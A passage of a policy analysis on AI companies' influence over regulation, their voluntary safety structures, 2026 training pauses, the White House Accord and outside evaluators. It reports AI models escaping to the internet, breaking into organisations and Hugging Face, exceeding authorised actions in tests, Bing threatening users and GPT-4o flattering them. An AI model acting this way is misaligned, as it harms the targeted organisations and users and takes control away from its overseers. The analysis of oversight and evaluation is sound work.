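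Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after he investigated the panel's links with people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. But an expert with no connection to the industry may know too little about its newest systems to be much use.

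The outside evaluators whom Amodei and other executives want to let into their companies have similar conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that test or study AI, said in an open letter that frontier developers should use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the members depend on the same philanthropists and exchange staff with the industry. For example, the head of one organisation, Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

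People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to its detailed standard on independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argued that the standard overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thought the standard could do nothing about an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

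Any private standard would struggle to solve that last problem, because the company decides who gets access. But Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a test result that an evaluator changed to please a developer or a donor. He also dismisses the fear that AI could destroy humanity as a crank claim, so his disagreement with many of these organisations goes beyond their independence. Former employees of AI companies may be good evaluators because they know where problems are likely to be. A public agency that chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers could use that knowledge without leaving them dependent on developers for their next job.

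### Whether to wait for more evidence

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI's dangers, so they can benefit from demands for more evidence before regulation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to first understand how much danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

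There are good reasons for this caution. A rule based on a mistaken guess may block useful products and stay in force long after people recognise the mistake. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from future AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics proposed that governments require strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse.

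Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use an engineer's worried email in court. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

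Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence and usually cost less. They answer the objection that such evidence might lead to stricter laws later by saying that a democracy should not need protection from information.

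A rule on objectives is closer to a substantive rule, so their argument supports it only indirectly. A legislator who followed their advice would first require companies to disclose what they train chatbots to achieve and how this affects users, then decide whether to ban anything. This order makes sense when the harm is uncertain and easy to reverse, but less so for a product that may already be contributing to teenagers' deaths, since each year spent gathering evidence exposes more teenagers to the harm.

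Casper and colleagues also criticised the academics' 2024 article for not disclosing conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 authors, including a vice-president of Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had business affiliations that the article did not list. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead Newsom's expert group. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so a legislator still could not tell from the article who might gain from a delay.

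The two sides have moved closer on substance. In a revised article published in Science in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the group Li helped lead, also discussed "evidence-generating" policy and acknowledged that developers know things governments and the public do not. SB 53 is largely a process law. People who simply wanted to delay regulation would be unlikely to make these proposals, though the proposals would still leave companies free to train chatbots for engagement while the evidence accumulated.

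It is less clear who should judge when there is enough evidence. Bommasani (2025) proposed a role for one of the largest AI research conferences in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. The conference's members understand the technology, but they are closely tied to the industry. Casper and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference.

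### How to show that information changed a rule

Suppose an agency drops a testing requirement after a developer sends it data on false alarms. To show that the data caused the change, a researcher would need the earlier draft, the date officials received the data and some record of why they acted. She would also have to rule out that they would have dropped the requirement anyway, perhaps by comparing it with a similar requirement that no company had sent anything about. To call this regulatory capture, she would also have to show that the change harmed the public.

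None of the three studies attempted this. The record of the EU's Code of Practice comes closer, but it lacks the drafters' reasons.

Researchers could establish the cause more directly with an experiment. They might offer briefings from independent experts to a random half of legislators' offices and see whether those legislators voted differently on AI amendments. But a legislature may have too few members to reveal an effect. If 20% of legislators without a briefing backed a stricter clause and 30% of those with one did, a study would need about 580 legislators, split evenly between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Congress has only 535 voting members.

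Agenda-setting, which worried the experts most in 2024, is even harder to detect. If officials never learn that a company rewards its chatbot for prolonging conversations, they may never propose a limit, so there will be no drafts or votes to study. The European Commission can look for some of these cases because the AI Act lets it ask developers what they designed a model to optimise for. It could then compare their answers with what they told legislators.

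## What the companies do when no law compels them

AI's owners can also limit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each created a body meant to put the company's public mission ahead of profit. Several developers interrupted valuable work in 2026, and six companies made safety promises at the White House. If owners give up money or speed voluntarily, that is evidence against the prediction that they will resist binding rules.

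### OpenAI's nonprofit and its conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm under the charity's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity.

The charity's control proved limited in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back days later. The board had the legal right to remove him, but staff threatened to leave, and many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman then lost their seats. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's later effort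 to restructure to this episode.

OpenAI at first wanted to end the nonprofit's control altogether. But Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 both officials let it turn the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's, without the old caps on investors' profits. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions:

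- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
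- The nonprofit had a year to seat at least two directors, including that chair, who are not also directors of the company.

The second condition is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which only has to balance profit against other interests. The agreement OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) puts this condition in the company's founding documents. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, the nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its powers, and they can go to court over a breach.

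Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use these powers. It can remove the company's directors, but if all but two of its own directors also sit on the company's board, they would mostly be deciding whether to remove themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had urged the officials to block the conversion, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It judged the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission.

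OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and left it in place only after two officials objected. The conditions are therefore weak evidence of self-restraint and better evidence that officials with legal authority can win concessions from a company that badly wants their consent.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders limited their own control though no official asked them to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies this by arguing that customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company but the general public can't, so directors who answer only to shareholders will tend to neglect the public's interests. This reasoning is close to the model of an owner who bears only part of the harm.

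Anthropic gave a special class of shares to a trust. The shares let its five trustees elect a majority of the company's board and remove the directors they elect. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They have no direct power over products, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to intervene in ordinary business. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

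Shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who helped design the Trust, presents this power as a fail-safe for an experiment. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the worry that shareholders could use it to overrule the trustees. Since the founders now hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, outside investors probably couldn't do this without them, but the Trust is much less protected from the founders themselves.

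The trustees would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. If the directors they chose dismissed Dario Amodei over safety and the share price fell by a fifth, the average employee's $44 million of shares would lose almost $9 million on paper. The Trust has not publicly faced such a test.

### The pledge to pause that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, it would stop training or releasing that model until they were, whatever its competitors did.

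Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on a published list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and on regular Risk Reports about Anthropic's models.

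Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not followed with their own rules, which the company had hoped for in 2023. And some of the safeguards it expected to need, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile state, were probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its competitors carried on.

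The newsletter Transformer called the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, liked the emphasis on open reporting. But he told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

Kaplan's reason is the logic of the two-developer game, and it is consistent with a sincere wish for a law that binds everyone. But the promise lapsed just when keeping it might have required a sacrifice. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead and needs three months to finish a safeguard. The old policy would have required it to wait, whereas the new one lets it argue that waiting would only hand the lead to a less careful developer.

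OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception. The version of its Preparedness Framework published in April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes, because a developer may rewrite its published framework if it gives its reasons within 30 days.

### The pauses of 2026

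Later that year developers held back several times, mostly after their own systems had attacked or reached computers they were not supposed to touch.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** some training of its latest models | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | Yes, by 28 August |
| **OpenAI:** training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
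| **OpenAI:** October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests | Open-ended | Not known |
| **Anthropic:** outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training | Apparently, for the training |
| **Meta:** release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not known | Not known |

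OpenAI's first pause was only partial, as smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI denied that it was simply reacting to the attack and said the new measures were part of a general tightening as models improved (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, so the pause can't have delayed its main product for long.

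About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another model escaped. This time the company stopped much more of its work. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September, the date other reports give. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, which the company fixed before resuming work, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

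OpenAI decided for itself when the systems were safe enough. It described the restart publicly on 23 October, about three weeks later. The day before, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, said they too had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The pause evidently led to real repairs, but an outside inspector might have asked for more before letting training resume.

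OpenAI wrote that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. A rough estimate is possible with an invented one. If the delayed models would eventually bring in an extra $20 billion a year, an 11-day delay costs

$20 billion × 11 / 365 ≈ $600 million,

or about 0.05% of OpenAI's reported value of $1.25 trillion. The true cost could be much higher if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. It could also be much lower, because staff and computers can do other work during a pause.

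OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) shows the company acting on tests that outsiders could not see. OpenAI could have released the model with a warning and left customers to manage the risk, as software companies often do. But businesses have little use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so caution also protected OpenAI's sales.

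Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It later put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called very substantial. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, six weeks used up about half of that lead. The delay also made Amodei's campaign for a law more credible, though it was shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. He also wants the legally required wait to come after a new model is trained, not before.

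Meta's delay is the hardest to assess, because Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry had no need to slow down together. Delaying one model when a company sees a problem supports his view that firms can manage their own risks, but it is little evidence of what Meta would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between OpenAI's second pause and its restart, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the four steps that each company promised to take:

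1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. This covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it reveals.
3. Bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same things.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee both sets of findings.

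Banks and other public companies already use similar layers of control, so the design is sensible. But the Accord is a single page that puts no agency in charge and sets no standard for auditors to apply. A company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), corporate "self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

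A company could also complete all four steps and still release a dangerous model. The Accord requires someone to find problems and someone to hear about them, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much. SB 53 doesn't either, but unlike the Accord, it lets California fine a developer that breaks its own rules.

Courts might still enforce such promises indirectly. Consumer-protection law generally forbids companies to deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could be sued. Bonta made a similar argument in November when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging, among other things, that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). If he wins, companies may keep their promises more carefully or make vaguer ones.

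The signatories did not set themselves deadlines until 3 December, more than two months after the ceremony. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, also the deadline for minimum internal standards. In early December it was therefore too soon to say whether the companies had kept the Accord.

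### Whether the outside evaluators have arrived

In September, Amodei and Altman both pledged that their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, would give evaluators near-employee access, which is more than the Accord asks. By the end of November both companies had signed up evaluators, but on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; can publish without approval |
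| **SecureBio** | Anthropic | The part of its August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| **Faculty**, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Models' abilities and behaviour | Early stage, with more limited access |
| **Apollo Research** | OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| **METR** | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest training run of one kind, and its monitoring | Access mainly to that run |
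| **Transluce** | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| **Goodfire** | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic may redact narrowly defined information but can't veto a finding, and METR may publicly question the redactions. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not itself publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

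Reuters reported that, in the talks that led to these terms, both companies first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Anthropic also chose an organisation whose staff had criticised its retreat on pausing, an unlikely choice for a company seeking a friendly reviewer.

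OpenAI has not yet met Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the four organisations OpenAI chose but argued that access limited to particular projects falls well short of what an employee has. He also noted that OpenAI presented its agreements with them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The agreements are the first phase of a longer programme, so OpenAI could still widen access.

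The terms do give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least lets readers know where the gaps are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

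The pilots are also short. A four-month pilot starting in mid-November ends in mid-March 2027, and its evaluators can't check what OpenAI trains after they leave. A six-week project, such as the one in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, could finish before a model has gone from training to release.

Money may compromise the evaluators' independence to different degrees. Accenture's contract with Anthropic is worth about $200 million a year, less than 0.5% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose it, but its much smaller subsidiary, Faculty, might find that harder. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. That suggests some independence, though the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on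 good terms with OpenAI.

### Restraint, or a response to harm and investigation

OpenAI's critics point out that its pauses came only after something had gone wrong. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", and counted it as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleged that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes. If he is right, the company kept going despite private warnings until the damage became public. No court has decided the case, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

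On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Even the August pause may therefore have come under legal pressure, though it is not clear when the companies learned of the inquiry.

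The timing fits the agreements with evaluators less well. OpenAI signed them on 16 November, the day Bonta sued, but Transluce had announced its part three days earlier. The lawsuit can't have caused them, though the threat of one might have helped. OpenAI said only that the assessments "support our commitments" under the Accord, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act.

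Self-interest could explain the pauses even without an investigation. Suppose another attack would cut OpenAI's value by 1%, or $12.5 billion. On the invented figures above, the September pause cost $600 million, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another attack by five percentage points. A company that cared only about its owners might well have paused for 11 days. In the earlier model, public attention and lawsuits had raised the share of the harm that OpenAI would bear.

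Self-interest explains some of the other decisions less well. Anthropic gave METR the right to criticise it publicly weeks before its initial public offering, when a bad report could have cost its owners a great deal. Its six-week delay gave competitors time they could use. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when the problem had appeared only in its own tests. Each decision also had some commercial benefit, such as reassuring customers, but a company that wanted only to look careful could have given up less.

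The owners have been most willing to slow down when a model might escape control, which would threaten their own business as well as everyone else. They have shown less restraint with profitable products that harm particular users. The Associated Press reported that by November at least eight other states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults. OpenAI answered that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. OpenAI did withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o without a law requiring it, but by then the flattery had become a public embarrassment.

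Apollo's first report will examine what OpenAI's training rewards, so the public may learn more about a developer's objectives from it than from the disclosures state laws require. Apollo will look for rewards that encourage a model to undermine human control, but nobody has asked it to look for ones that encourage it to keep people talking.
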